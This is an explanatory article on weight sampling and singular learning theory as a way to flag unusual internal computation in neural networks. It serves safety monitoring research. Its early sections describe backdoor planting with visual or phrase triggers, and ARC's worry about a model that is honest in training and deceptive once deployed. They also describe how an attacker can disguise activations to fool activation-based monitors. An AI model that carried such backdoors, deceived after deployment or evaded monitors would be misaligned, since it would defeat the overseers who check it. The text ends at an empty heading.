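# Sampling the Weights Around a Trained Neural Network to Detect Unusual Internal Computation

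## Trained weights, nearby weights and how an output was produced

In weight sampling, a researcher makes many small random changes to a trained neural network's weights and records how its errors on particular inputs change. The researcher can then estimate how tightly the training data constrain each part of the network, and which inputs depend on the same parts. One use is safety monitoring. If the errors on some input change differently from those on ordinary inputs, the network may have handled that input by an unusual internal process, even though its output looks fine. The mathematics comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many different settings produce the same behavior. Sumio Watanabe set out the theory in a 2009 book.

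### Weights, loss and training

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label, through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. The adjustable numbers in those steps are its weights. A toy image classifier has thousands of them and a large language model has billions. The values of the weights determine the network's output for every possible input.

Training finds the values. For each training example one can compute a loss, a number that is small when the network puts high probability on the right answer and large when it does not. The training loss adds these up:

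$$L_n(w) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(z_i; w)$$

Here $w$ is the list of all weights, $z_i$ is the $i$-th of $n$ examples, and $\ell(z_i; w)$ is the loss on that example. Training starts from random weights and repeatedly shifts them slightly in a direction that lowers the loss on a small batch of examples. It ends at one setting of the weights, called the trained weights.

The loss measures how good a network's answers are, not how the network reached them. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, pointed out that two models can reach the same training loss in different ways, and that even two models that behave the same throughout training can behave differently after deployment. He worries about a model that behaves in training as a well-aligned one would and misbehaves later. More testing helps only to a point, because fully determining a model's behaviour would take an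 astronomical number of inputs, as *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* notes, and some of those are inputs nobody would want to give it.

The same difficulty arises inside a single model. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) illustrates it with an image classifier that labels a picture "airplane". Normally it does so because the picture has the features of an airplane, which it might recognize using, for example, a group of weights that detects wings. But suppose someone pasted a small checkerboard patch onto a few hundred training images and labelled them all "airplane". The trained network could then produce that label because of the wings in a photograph of a plane or because of the patch in the corner of a photograph of a frog.

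This kind of behaviour is called a backdoor. Someone plants it during training, and it appears only when the input contains a trigger, in this case the patch. Triggers can be much less conspicuous than a checkerboard. Attackers have used image changes that people cannot see, and in language models a trigger may be a phrase, a combination of phrases or a topic.

Anyone who looks at the picture of the frog can tell that the label is wrong. But when a photograph of a real airplane carries the patch, the label is correct, so checking it doesn't show whether the wings or the patch produced it.

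### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Mechanistic anomaly detection means flagging outputs that come from an unusual internal process, even if they look ordinary. Paul Christiano introduced it in 2022, describing joint work with Mark Xu at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theory-focused research organisation. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* starts with the example of a diamond in a vault, watched by several cameras. A machine-learning system predicts what the cameras will show over the next hour. In all the training cases, the cameras show a diamond because the diamond is there. If a robber swapped in a fake between two video frames or tampered with the cameras, the predicted images would look the same.

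ARC proposes first using cases known to be free of tampering to find the normal reason why the model predicts a diamond on camera, then testing whether that reason still accounts for the prediction in each new case. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for strange inputs instead, but a model may handle a strange input in its usual way or a harmless-looking one abnormally. For example, the classifier's wing detector may work well on a blurred photograph of a plane from below, even though that input is odd, while a crisp photograph with a patch in the corner might look ordinary.

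It is difficult to define a "reason" for a model's answer. ARC acknowledged that it had no adequate notion of explanation and was trying to build one. Weight sampling does not require one. It tests whether the model's answer on a given input reacts as its answers on normal inputs do when its weights are perturbed, but it does not explain why the model gave that answer. The main thing to establish about the method is whether similar reactions are good evidence of a shared reason.

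ARC's larger goal was to detect when a model that answered honestly in training, because it had concluded that it must, gives deliberately false answers once deployed. But ARC thought the honest and dishonest behaviour involved the same parts of the model. That makes this case harder than the case of a wing detector and a patch detector, which could in principle occupy different weights.

ARC recommended backdoors, which became the usual test case, because a backdoored model has two clearly different mechanisms, it is easy to check whether a detector worked, and researchers can make examples even in very small models. A demanding version of the test makes the defender commit to a detection method before the attacker decides how to insert the backdoor. ARC also distinguished recognising a triggered input when it arrives from finding a backdoor without ever seeing the trigger, and expected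 recognition to be radically easier.

Backdoors are also artificial, as ARC admitted. One of the more natural cases it suggested is a language model writing a story in which a character answers a factual question wrongly. The model may not know the answer, or it may be representing a character who doesn't. A detector that works only on planted triggers might be no use there. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) notes that backdoor detection typically assumes a rare codeword or pattern in the input, whereas anomaly detection is supposed to work without assuming how the abnormal behaviour arises.

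To judge what is normal, the detector needs a trusted set of examples on which the defender believes the model computes in its normal way. For the classifier, this could be a few dozen photographs that someone has checked for patches. A correct output is not enough to qualify an example, because the model also gives the correct output for a patched photograph of a real plane. Keenan and colleagues list the need for a trusted set among their method's limitations and concede that one may be hard to obtain in some settings.

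The choice of trusted examples can also mislead a detector. Johnston and colleagues tested detectors on language models trained to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it mentioned "Bob". In the original data, a detector could score well just by registering that "Alice" was missing. So they used sixteen names of each kind, built the trusted set from the easiest quarter of the questions with four of the Alice-like names, and tested on the hardest quarter with names the detector had not seen. Detection did not improve on almost any dataset and got much worse on many, so some of the earlier success had probably come from the name alone.

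### Outputs, activations and the response to small weight changes

A monitor that uses only outputs takes little compute and can be applied to any model, but it cannot distinguish a label based on wings from the same label based on a patch.

Most general-purpose detectors therefore use activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes as it turns an input into an output. Unlike the weights, activations change from input to input. A typical detector records the activations for every trusted example, computes their average and spread, and flags a new input if its activations are unusually far from the average relative to the spread. This usually takes one run of the network per input.

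Johnston and colleagues tried a wide range of such detectors on two language models, each with seven or eight billion weights, and found none that was effective across all models and tasks. The detectors tended to do better on arithmetic questions. On the other subjects, their average scores for one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, were all below 0.8, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, and many were close to guessing. An attacker who controls training can also disguise the activations by adding a penalty for any difference between those on triggered and clean inputs, so that the patched frog produces intermediate numbers much like those of a real plane. Keenan and colleagues give this weakness as their reason for looking elsewhere.

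Sampling nearby weights shows how the loss on an input responds to small weight changes. Suppose one random change weakens the classifier's wing detector. The loss rises on every photograph that relied on wings but hardly changes on the frog with the checkerboard patch. Another random change weakens whatever responds to the checkerboard, which raises the loss on the patched pictures but not on ordinary planes. After several hundred such changes, each picture has a list of losses. The lists for two ordinary planes rise and fall together because the classifier uses the same machinery for both, while the list for the patched frog varies differently.

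The loss on a new picture depends on which answer counts as correct, and in deployment nobody supplies that answer. Keenan and colleagues use the answer that the unaltered model gave. For the patched frog, they would track the loss on "airplane" rather than "frog", because the aim is to learn what supports the answer the model produced.

*The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025) applies the same idea to every pair of inputs in a collection. If the losses on two inputs move together across many weight changes, the paper takes this as evidence that the model treats the inputs similarly. The theory also implies that if two tasks use entirely separate weights, and the training loss is the sum of the two tasks' losses, then the loss on an input from one task should be uncorrelated with the loss on an input from the other.

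Real networks will seldom be so tidy. The wing detector and the patch detector probably share the early stages of processing, where the network picks out edges and colours, and both lead to the same "airplane" output. We should therefore expect some joint movement between a patched frog and a real plane, so anomaly detection has to rely on how much they move together. Two pictures might also move together merely because they share a label, so Adam and colleagues left out direct links between pictures with the same label when they drew a map of 10,000 photographs from these measurements.

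The method takes more compute than reading activations because it runs the network again for each altered setting of the weights. Keenan and colleagues see it as a complement to activation-based monitors, which would pick out candidates for it to confirm.

One can also confine the changes to a single part of the network and see which inputs it then handles worse. In work on language models, this part is usually a component, which *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) defines as one attention head or one MLP (multilayer perceptron) together with its weights. An attention head moves information between positions in a text, and an MLP transforms the information at each position separately. The paper's test model, Pythia-1B, has 16 layers with eight heads and one MLP each, for a total of 144 components.

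### Free directions

Many changes to a network's weights have no effect on its outputs. A common type of unit, the ReLU, passes on its input when the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Doubling all the weights leading into a ReLU and halving all those leading out leaves the network's outputs exactly the same. Hoogland gives the example of a dead neuron, a unit that outputs zero for every input. The weights that carry its output onward could take any value, because they are always multiplied by zero. Two weights may also affect the outputs only through their sum, so that raising one and lowering the other by the same amount changes nothing.

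A model with this property is singular because some changes to its weights leave its output probabilities unchanged, so the data cannot determine every weight. Neural networks have many such changes. Keenan and colleagues measured something close to this in a network of about 12,500 weights, small enough for an exact calculation, which they had trained on shrunken images of handwritten digits. They looked at directions, which are combined changes to many weights in fixed proportions. Of the roughly 12,500 independent directions, 127 accounted for 90% of the total curvature, which measures how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. This imbalance is very large, although the loss covered just 50 trusted images, all of the digit zero, and a calculation over all ten digits would presumably have turned up more steep directions.

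The size of an individual weight may therefore mean little, since the doubling-and-halving trick can change it at will. Comparing two models weight by weight is no better, because they can implement the same function with very different weights, or different kinds of function with very similar weights. Singular learning theory suggests studying the whole region of nearby weight settings that perform about as well as the trained one. In Ji and colleagues' comparison of the network to a machine, a circuit diagram shows the wiring, and this kind of measurement shows how far the parts can move before the machine does something different. They liken the sampling to dropping marbles near the bottom of a valley and noting how high each one comes to rest. If the valley is steep in many directions, the marbles end up higher on average.

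The random changes cannot be arbitrary, because heavy damage to the classifier would raise the loss on every picture and hide the difference between wings and patch. Researchers therefore draw weight settings from the local posterior, a distribution that favours low loss and stays near the trained weights. The same draws give an estimate of the local learning coefficient, which is roughly a count of the directions that are not free.

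An attacker who plants a backdoor needs the classifier to keep labelling ordinary pictures correctly so that nobody notices. Keenan and colleagues argue that the backdoor must therefore sit mostly in directions that clean pictures leave free. If they are right, this need for concealment makes the classifier's outputs on patched pictures respond differently from its outputs on clean ones. The argument is weaker for behaviour that nobody planted and that developed in the same weights as the model's ordinary skills.

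### Research groups

Much of this work comes from Timaeus, a research organisation announced in October 2023 to apply singular learning theory to AI safety. Timaeus was at first unsure whether the theory's quantities could be estimated in networks of realistic size, but by its review of 2024 it had scaled the main techniques to models with billions of weights. Its research director, Daniel Murfet, was a mathematician at the University of Melbourne until early 2025, according to MATS's *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani also work at Melbourne. Their detector builds on a sampling method from researchers associated with Timaeus, and they thank Zach Furman, who co-wrote *The Loss Kernel*, for discussions. Ji, Wang and Sun, at the University of California, Los Angeles, are less closely connected to Timaeus, so their comparison of the method with other ways of studying networks carries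 somewhat more weight.

In 2026 researchers from Timaeus and the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute founded Resolution, a nonprofit originally called Sequent. The founders include Murfet, Hoogland and Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist. Before a superintelligent system is trained, Resolution wants to have principled grounds for expecting it to be safe. Singular learning theory is one of several approaches it plans to fund and automate. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base grant of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs.

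## Drawing nearby weights and estimating how tightly the data fix them

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, wrote the local posterior, from which researchers draw nearby weights, as

$$p(w) \propto \exp\left(-n\beta\, L(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\right)$$

The trained weights are $w^*$, and $L(w)$ is the average loss over the $n$ training examples. The squared distance $\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared changes in the individual weights.

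The inverse temperature $n\beta$ sets how strongly the distribution concentrates on weights with low loss. At $n\beta = 10$, a weight setting that raises the average loss by 0.01 is about 10% less probable than an equally distant setting that leaves the loss unchanged. At $n\beta = 1{,}000$, it is about 22,000 times less probable. The name comes from physics, where the colder a system is, the closer it stays to its lowest energy.

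The localization strength $\gamma$ controls how strongly the draws are pulled back towards the trained weights $w^*$. This part of the formula is a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred at $w^*$. It matters most in free directions, where changing the weights does not change the loss. The draws spread around $w^*$ in these directions with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{\gamma}$, and without the pull they would drift away indefinitely.

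### The sampler

Nobody can tabulate this distribution for a billion weights, but one can draw from it approximately with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh introduced in 2011. Each step changes the weights by

$$\Delta w = \frac{\eta}{2}\Big[-n\beta\,\nabla L_B(w) + \gamma\,(w^* - w)\Big] + \sqrt{\eta}\,\xi$$

The gradient $\nabla L_B(w)$ is the direction in which the average loss on a small random batch $B$ rises fastest, so the first term moves the weights the opposite way, as a training step would. The second term pulls each weight back towards its trained value, with a force that grows with the distance between them. In the last term, $\xi$ is a new random number for each weight, drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1. The step size $\eta$ scales the first two terms and the noise.

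The noise keeps the weights from settling near one point. Over many small steps, the time they spend near each setting is roughly proportional to its probability under the local posterior. A step of SGLD takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, whereas a traditional sampler would need the gradient over the whole dataset at every step.

The whole procedure is short:

1. Choose $n\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\eta$. Start at the trained weights and compute the average loss there, $L(w^*)$.
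2. Pick a random batch of examples. Compute its average loss and gradient at the current weights, and record the loss.
3. Add up the three terms of the update and change the weights accordingly.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, anywhere from a hundred to tens of thousands of times.
5. Discard the early part of the run, during which the weights are still spreading out from their starting point. The settings that remain are the draws.
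6. Average the recorded losses over the draws, subtract $L(w^*)$ and multiply by $n\beta$.

The number from step 6 estimates the local learning coefficient. To compare individual inputs, a researcher would also record the loss on each input at every draw.

Run lengths vary widely. Lau and colleagues took 10,000 steps for networks with about a thousand weights and 50,000 for those with 100,000 or more, and kept only the last tenth of each run. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (Chen and Murfet, 2025) reports runs of only 100 steps on Pythia-6.9B, a language model with 6.9 billion weights, using $n\beta = 10$, $\gamma = 300$ and step sizes of 0.0001 and 0.00001.

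A hundred steps may be too few. After 100 steps of the plain update above, the weights in a free direction would reach about 95% of their final variance with the larger step size, but only 26% with the smaller. Some samplers, such as the one in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), adapt the step size to each weight, which changes these figures. In any case, there is no theoretical guarantee that SGLD has converged, as *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) points out.

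### The local learning coefficient

Consider all the weight settings near $w^*$ whose loss exceeds $L(w^*)$ by less than some tolerance $\epsilon$, and call their volume $V(\epsilon)$. As the tolerance falls, the volume shrinks. The local learning coefficient (LLC), written $\lambda$, is the exponent with which it does so:

$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda} \quad \text{as } \epsilon \to 0$$

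Strictly, the loss in this definition is the average over all the data the source could produce, and the training set is a sample of that data.

If a model has a single weight $w$ and its loss is $w^2$, the loss is below $\epsilon$ when $w$ lies between $-\sqrt{\epsilon}$ and $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. This interval has length $2\epsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. If the loss is $w^4$, the interval has length $2\epsilon^{1/4}$ and $\lambda = 1/4$. Lowering $\epsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.0001 shrinks the first interval from 0.2 to 0.02, but the second only from 0.63 to 0.2. The data still constrain the weight in the second case, but less tightly.

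For two weights with a loss of $(u+v)^2$, the low-loss settings form a strip along the line $u = -v$, with width proportional to $\epsilon^{1/2}$. So $\lambda$ is again 1/2 despite the second weight, because the data fix the sum of the weights and leave their difference free. A weight that never affects the output adds nothing to $\lambda$. If the data fix all $d$ weights of a model as in the $w^2$ example, $\lambda = d/2$. Twice the LLC is therefore an effective count of constrained directions, in which a direction like $w^4$ counts as half.

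The LLC, $\lambda$, can also be read as roughly the number of extra bits of information about the weights needed to halve the excess loss once that loss is already small.

Some losses add a logarithm to the formula. For $u^2v^2$, the low-loss region is a cross with long arms along the two axes, and its volume is proportional to $\epsilon^{1/2}\log(1/\epsilon)$. The exponent is still 1/2, but the logarithm makes it hard to measure.

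Lau and colleagues prove that the LLC stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates that preserves the loss. One example is doubling the weights into a ReLU and halving those out of it. Such a change scales volumes by a bounded factor, so it does not affect the exponent.

A network with a low LLC can still compute a complicated function. Lau and colleagues construct a model with one weight that blends two functions, $w^8 f_1(x) + (1 - w^8) f_2(x)$, where $f_1$ returns its input unchanged and $f_2$ is a random lookup table. The model computes $f_1$ at $w = 1$, where its LLC is 1/2, and the lookup table at $w = 0$, where its LLC is only 1/16 because small changes to $w$ barely affect the output there. They suspect that this is less of a problem in real networks, but nobody has shown this.

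### Curvature in singular models

The flatness of the loss is an older measure of how much the weights can change while the loss stays low. It is calculated from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, whose eigenvalues are the curvatures in a set of perpendicular directions. For a bowl-shaped loss, the volume of weight settings with low loss is inversely proportional to the square root of the product of these curvatures.

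In a singular model some of the curvatures are zero, so their product is zero and the predicted volume is infinite. As *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* explains, the standard fix adds a small constant to the zero curvatures, which replaces the infinite volume with a very large one that depends on the constant. Losses that differ only in their higher-order terms have the same Hessian at the minimum, so the Hessian can't be used to tell them apart. For example, $w^4$ and $w^6$ both have zero curvature at $w = 0$, but their LLCs are 1/4 and 1/6. Doubling the weights into a ReLU and halving the weights out of it also changes the curvatures without changing the network's outputs.

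Counting the non-zero curvatures works better than multiplying them. Half the count is a lower bound on the LLC, and Ji and colleagues prove that it equals the LLC when the number of directions that affect the predictions is the same at all nearby settings. This condition holds for $(u+v)^2$, where one non-zero curvature gives the correct 1/2, but not for $w^4$, where the count gives 0. The case against using the Hessian is therefore strongest for losses like $w^4$. Ji and colleagues investigated empirically how much such losses matter in a trained language model, Pythia-1B.

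### From free energy to an estimator

Measuring a volume in a billion dimensions is hopeless, so Lau and colleagues approach the exponent through the free energy, which summarises how much good weight space surrounds $w^*$:

$$F = -\log \int \exp\big(-n L(w)\big)\,\varphi(w)\,dw$$

Here $\varphi$ is the Gaussian that keeps the integral near $w^*$. Watanabe proved that, for large $n$,

$$F \approx n L(w^*) + \lambda \log n$$

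The logarithm arises because only settings whose average loss is within about $1/n$ of $L(w^*)$ contribute much to the integral. These settings fill a volume proportional to $(1/n)^{\lambda}$, and the negative logarithm of that volume is $\lambda \log n$.

We could solve this for $\lambda$ if we knew $F$, but $F$ is an integral over all the weights and is hard to compute directly. In 2013 Watanabe introduced an approximation, the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC), that a sampler can estimate. It is the average of the total loss $nL(w)$ over weights drawn at $\beta = 1/\log n$, and it matches $F$ in its leading terms.

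To see why this works, write $t = n\beta$, and let $K(w) = L(w) - L(w^*)$ be the excess loss. By the same reasoning as before, the integral of $\exp(-tK(w))\,\varphi(w)$ is roughly proportional to $t^{-\lambda}$, so minus its logarithm is $\lambda \log t$ plus a constant. Differentiating minus the logarithm of the integral with respect to $t$ gives exactly the average of $K$ over the draws, an identity that Plummer (2026), in *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning*, proves in a few lines. Differentiating $\lambda \log t$ gives $\lambda/t$. The average excess loss is therefore about $\lambda/t$, and multiplying by $t$ yields the estimator:

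$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[L(w)\big] - L(w^*)\Big)$$

With $\beta = 1/\log n$, the average total loss comes to $nL(w^*) + \lambda \log n$, which is Watanabe's expression for $F$.

Statisticians had used this method for the global learning coefficient, which describes the best weight settings anywhere in the model. In a large network, the sampler would first have to find those settings, which *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) describes as a far harder task. Lau and colleagues avoided the search by centring the Gaussian on the weights training had already found.

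Two steps in this derivation are weaker than the rest. The first replaces the small ball around $w^*$ in the definition of the LLC with a Gaussian, which has no sharp edge. Lau and colleagues only conjecture that both give the same coefficient, under conditions on $\gamma$ that they leave to future work. Their tests support the conjecture, since the estimates were accurate in simplified networks with known coefficients and up to 100 million weights.

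Second, researchers rarely use Watanabe's temperature. With a million training examples, it would make $n\beta$ about 72,000, compared with the 10 used for Pythia-6.9B. Chen and Murfet explain that the sampler behaves better at other temperatures, and they cite a theorem of Watanabe's that allows $\beta$ to be any fixed multiple of $1/\log n$. But that theorem describes the limit as $n$ grows, so it doesn't show how large the error is for a particular dataset at a temperature thousands of times higher.

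### One direction worked out

The simplest case shows how much the settings matter. Suppose the loss depends on a single weight and has curvature $\mu$, so that the excess loss is $\frac{1}{2}\mu(w - w^*)^2$. The local posterior is then exactly a bell curve with variance $1/(n\beta\mu + \gamma)$. The average excess loss is half of $\mu$ times this variance, and multiplying by $n\beta$ gives

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{x}{1+x}, \qquad x = \frac{n\beta\,\mu}{\gamma}$$

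The ratio $x$ compares the hold of the data on the weight with the pull back towards $w^*$. The estimate is about 0.045 when $x$ is 0.1, 0.25 when $x$ is 1 and 0.45 when $x$ is 10. The true LLC is 0.5 for any positive curvature, however small. For a direction with curvature 3, three reasonable-looking choices of settings produce all three values:

| $n\beta$ | $\gamma$ | $x$ | Estimate | True LLC |
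|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300 | 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 30 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 30 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.5 |

So the estimate varies by a factor of ten with the settings here, although the quantity it estimates does not depend on them. The first row uses the Pythia-6.9B settings, under which a direction needs a curvature of 30 to contribute half its true value to the estimate.

The contributions from multiple quadratic directions add up, and Ji and colleagues note that the sum is half of what David MacKay in 1992 called the effective number of well-determined parameters. When $x$ is large in some directions and tiny in the rest, this number is roughly a count of the large-$x$ directions. When $x$ is small in every direction, the sum reduces to $n\beta/2\gamma$ times the total curvature. A thousand directions with $x = 0.01$ then contribute about as much as ten that the data fix tightly.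 The estimate therefore measures curvature and has the same sensitivity to doubling and halving weights that the LLC was meant to avoid.

If $\gamma$ is very small, the pull is weak and the draws travel far along free directions. In Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues found that standard localization let the draws move each weight by several times its own size, which changed the model's predictions. When localization was strong enough to preserve the predictions, the pull determined where the draws went and the data had almost no influence. A very large $n\beta$ narrows the distribution in the directions the data constrain, so the sampler must take smaller steps. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) warns that if $n\beta$ is too small, the draws may cross into a different low-loss region.

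When the loss is not quadratic, the LLC estimate can converge far more slowly as $n\beta$ grows. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, derives an exact formula for the estimate when the loss is $u^2v^2$, whose true LLC is 0.5. With $n\beta = 10{,}000$ and $\gamma = 0.25$, a perfect sampler would return about 0.43. Making $n\beta$ ten thousand times larger would raise this only to about 0.46.

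The estimator also assumes that $w^*$ is a minimum of the loss. If the loss instead slopes at a constant steepness $g$, the draws move downhill, their average loss falls below $L(w^*)$, and the estimate is $-(n\beta)^2 g^2/\gamma$. Cai observed this effect in five small networks trained to read handwritten digits. The usual estimator averaged about $-3{,}161$ after one pass through the training data, which is meaningless as a count of directions, and about 253 after 40 passes. A moderate slope can lower the estimate without making it negative, so positive estimates may also contain some of this error.

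### One component or one kind of data

The LLC of a whole network gives little information about where in the network the constraints lie. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines refined versions of the LLC.

To refine the estimate by component, one holds all the other weights at their trained values and measures how the volume of low-loss settings shrinks within a single component, such as an attention head. The sampler then updates only that head's weights. To refine the estimate by data, one replaces the training data with another dataset, such as computer code, in both the gradient and the average loss. Combining the two refinements gives an estimate of how tightly code constrains a single head.

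Refined LLCs do not add up to the LLC of the whole. In the example $(u+v)^2$, each weight, treated as a component with the other held fixed, has a refined LLC of 1/2, but the two together also have an LLC of 1/2. A high refined LLC therefore means that the rest of the network, at its current weights, depends on that component, though another component might still compensate if it were free to change.

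Refining by data makes the assumption of a minimum harder to meet. Training balances all kinds of text, so the trained weights are unlikely to be the best nearby weights for code alone. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot check for a minimum even on the full training data, and that they cannot guarantee that the values are accurate in language models. They do expect the estimates to rank heads correctly by their coefficients. The quadratic example supports this when the components have similarly shaped losses, because the estimate always rises with curvature. It supports this less when comparing a head that has a few steep directions with one that has many shallow ones, since their order can change with the settings.

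### The finite-data objection

Watanabe's results describe what happens as the amount of data goes to infinity while the model stays the same. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that they are also exact only for Bayesian learning. Networks learn by gradient descent, and this difference matters more for claims about why training finds simple solutions than for sampling around trained weights, where the researcher chooses the distribution.

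The problem of infinite data is more serious. Vaintrob, who has used the LLC estimator in his own research, explains it in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. He accepts the theorems but doubts that they describe real networks. In the worst case, the amount of data needed for the theory to become accurate grows exponentially with some power of the number of weights. The theory also requires the loss to be exactly singular, and almost any small imperfection removes the singularity.

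A loss of $w^4 + 0.001w^2$ illustrates the second point. Its true LLC is 1/2, because the quadratic term is larger than $w^4$ close enough to zero. But the quadratic term dominates only at tolerances below about one millionth, and at every larger tolerance the volume shrinks as if $\lambda$ were 1/4. If most of the flat directions in a real network are only nearly flat, then the true LLC is close to half the number of weights for almost every network, so it is useless for comparing them. Exact symmetries, such as the doubling and halving around a ReLU, do create exactly flat directions, but Vaintrob considers their effect small next to what the experiments find.

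Vaintrob gives two examples in which he thinks singular learning theory fails even as an approximation. The first is a network that learns modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. A different theory, designed for systems with very many parts, correctly predicts this network's behaviour. The leading term of its free energy comes from how the neurons' weights are distributed, not from any single low-loss basin. The second example is approximating a large weight matrix by a product of two thinner ones. Singular learning theory would apply if the large matrix contained only a few strong patterns. In real networks the strengths of the patterns fall off gradually, so there is no natural cutoff, and treating the weak ones as zero gives the wrong growth rate for the free energy.

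He still calls several of the experimental results very good. He proposes interpreting $\hat\lambda$ as a heat capacity, which describes how a system responds at a given temperature, without assuming that a singularity explains it.

### Temperature as resolution

Chen and Murfet offer a partial answer. They divide the patterns in a body of text into modes, ordered by strength. For a simple kind of word pair, the strength is the square root of the pair's probability. Removing the modes below some cutoff leaves a coarser version of the data, which they call the effective distribution. They prove that if the network's predictions and gradients are almost unaffected by the difference between the full and coarse data, the LLC estimates for the two will be close.

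In their view, the estimate describes the loss landscape of the patterns the network has learned and leaves out the rare patterns it has not. The inverse temperature sets the resolution, because raising $n\beta$ magnifies small differences in loss and so lets weaker modes affect the result. The loss $w^4 + 0.001w^2$ behaves the same way. With a weak pull, the estimate is near 1/4 when $n\beta$ is far below a million and near 1/2 when it is far above. Either value is informative if one knows the temperature at which it holds.

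This may also explain how estimates can be sensible when the trained weights are not at a minimum of the true loss, since the weights could be at a minimum of the effective loss. Chen and Murfet say they do not completely resolve this question.

The theorem also requires $n\beta$ times the largest curvature to be smaller than $\gamma$, which in the quadratic example means $x < 1$ in every direction. Each direction then contributes less than 0.25 to the estimate, under half its true value. The proof therefore covers only settings at which the pull outweighs the data in every direction and the estimate falls well short of the LLC. With the Pythia-6.9B settings, every curvature must be below 30. Chen and Murfet found no measurements for large language models, but an image network with only 270,000 weights had a maximum curvature of about 150. They suggest halving $n\beta$ and doubling $\gamma$,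 which would raise the limit to 120 and reduce each $x$ by a factor of four. They give plausibility arguments for the requirement that the network hardly reacts to rare modes.

The reply therefore explains reasonably well what the estimate measures at a finite temperature, but it does not show that this is the LLC of Watanabe's theory. On that narrower point, Chen and Murfet's view is close to that of Vaintrob, who also treats the estimate as a property of the network at a chosen temperature. A comparison between two networks or two components is more convincing if it holds when $n\beta$ and $\gamma$ change.

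Resolution matters particularly for rare behaviour. Suppose a mechanism operates on one training example in a thousand, and that on those examples the loss has a curvature of 100 in some direction that no other example uses. The curvature of the average loss in that direction is then only 0.1. At $n\beta = 10$ and $\gamma = 300$ this gives $x \approx 0.003$, and the direction adds less than 0.002 to the estimated LLC, so it is almost indistinguishable from a direction the data don't constrain at all. The draws also move almost freely along this direction, which raises the loss on the rare examples by about 0.17 on average and leaves the loss on all the others unchanged. The mechanism would therefore show up clearly in the losses on individual inputs, even though it barely affects the LLC.

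## Reading the draws for connections between inputs and parts of the network

The LLC reduces a sampling run to one number, but the losses on individual inputs form a table with one row per draw and one column per input. Each column is one input's loss trace. Two columns have positive covariance when their losses tend to rise on the same draws.

These covariances also predict the effects of small changes to the training data. The covariance between any quantity computed from the weights and the loss on a training example gives, up to a minus sign and a constant factor, the rate at which the quantity's average over the local posterior changes as that example's weight in the training loss increases. A single sampling run can therefore cover many such changes.

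### Why a covariance predicts a response

An observable $\phi(w)$ is any number computed from a weight setting $w$, such as the loss on a test picture. For $T$ equally weighted draws $w_1, \dots, w_T$ from the local posterior, the average of $\phi$ is $\bar\phi = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \phi(w_t)$.

Now let one training example $z$ count $1+\varepsilon$ times instead of once. The local posterior contains the factor $\exp(-n\beta L(w))$, and $nL(w)$ is the sum of the losses on all the training examples. The extra weight therefore multiplies the probability of each setting $w$ by $\exp(-\beta\varepsilon\,\ell_z(w))$, where $\ell_z(w)$ is the loss on $z$. Nobody has to run the sampler again, because the old draws still represent the new distribution if each one counts in proportion to this factor. For small $\varepsilon$ the factor is about $1-\beta\varepsilon\,\ell_z(w_t)$, and the new average is

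$$\bar\phi_\varepsilon \approx \frac{\sum_t \phi(w_t)\,\big(1-\beta\varepsilon\,\ell_z(w_t)\big)}{\sum_t \big(1-\beta\varepsilon\,\ell_z(w_t)\big)} \approx \bar\phi - \beta\varepsilon\,\big(\overline{\phi\,\ell_z} - \bar\phi\,\bar\ell_z\big)$$

The last bracket is the covariance of $\phi$ and $\ell_z$ across the draws. Dividing the change by $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\frac{d\bar\phi}{d\varepsilon} = -\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(\phi, \ell_z)$$

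*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) illustrates the argument with a cloud of dots. Draws with a high loss on $z$ get less weight, and the others get more. The average of $\phi$ falls if $\phi$ tends to be high on the draws that lose weight, but stays the same if $\phi$ has no relation to the loss on $z$, because the changes cancel.

Physicists call this the fluctuation–response relation, or more loosely the fluctuation–dissipation theorem. For example, how a magnet fluctuates with no external field determines how it responds to a weak one. Statisticians have used the same identity since at least the 1990s. It also holds for singular models and for any amount of data.

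But this prediction is about the average over the sampled weights, which stay near the original trained weights. A network trained from scratch on the changed data could end up with different weights, so only retraining can test whether the prediction holds for real networks.

### Five draws by hand

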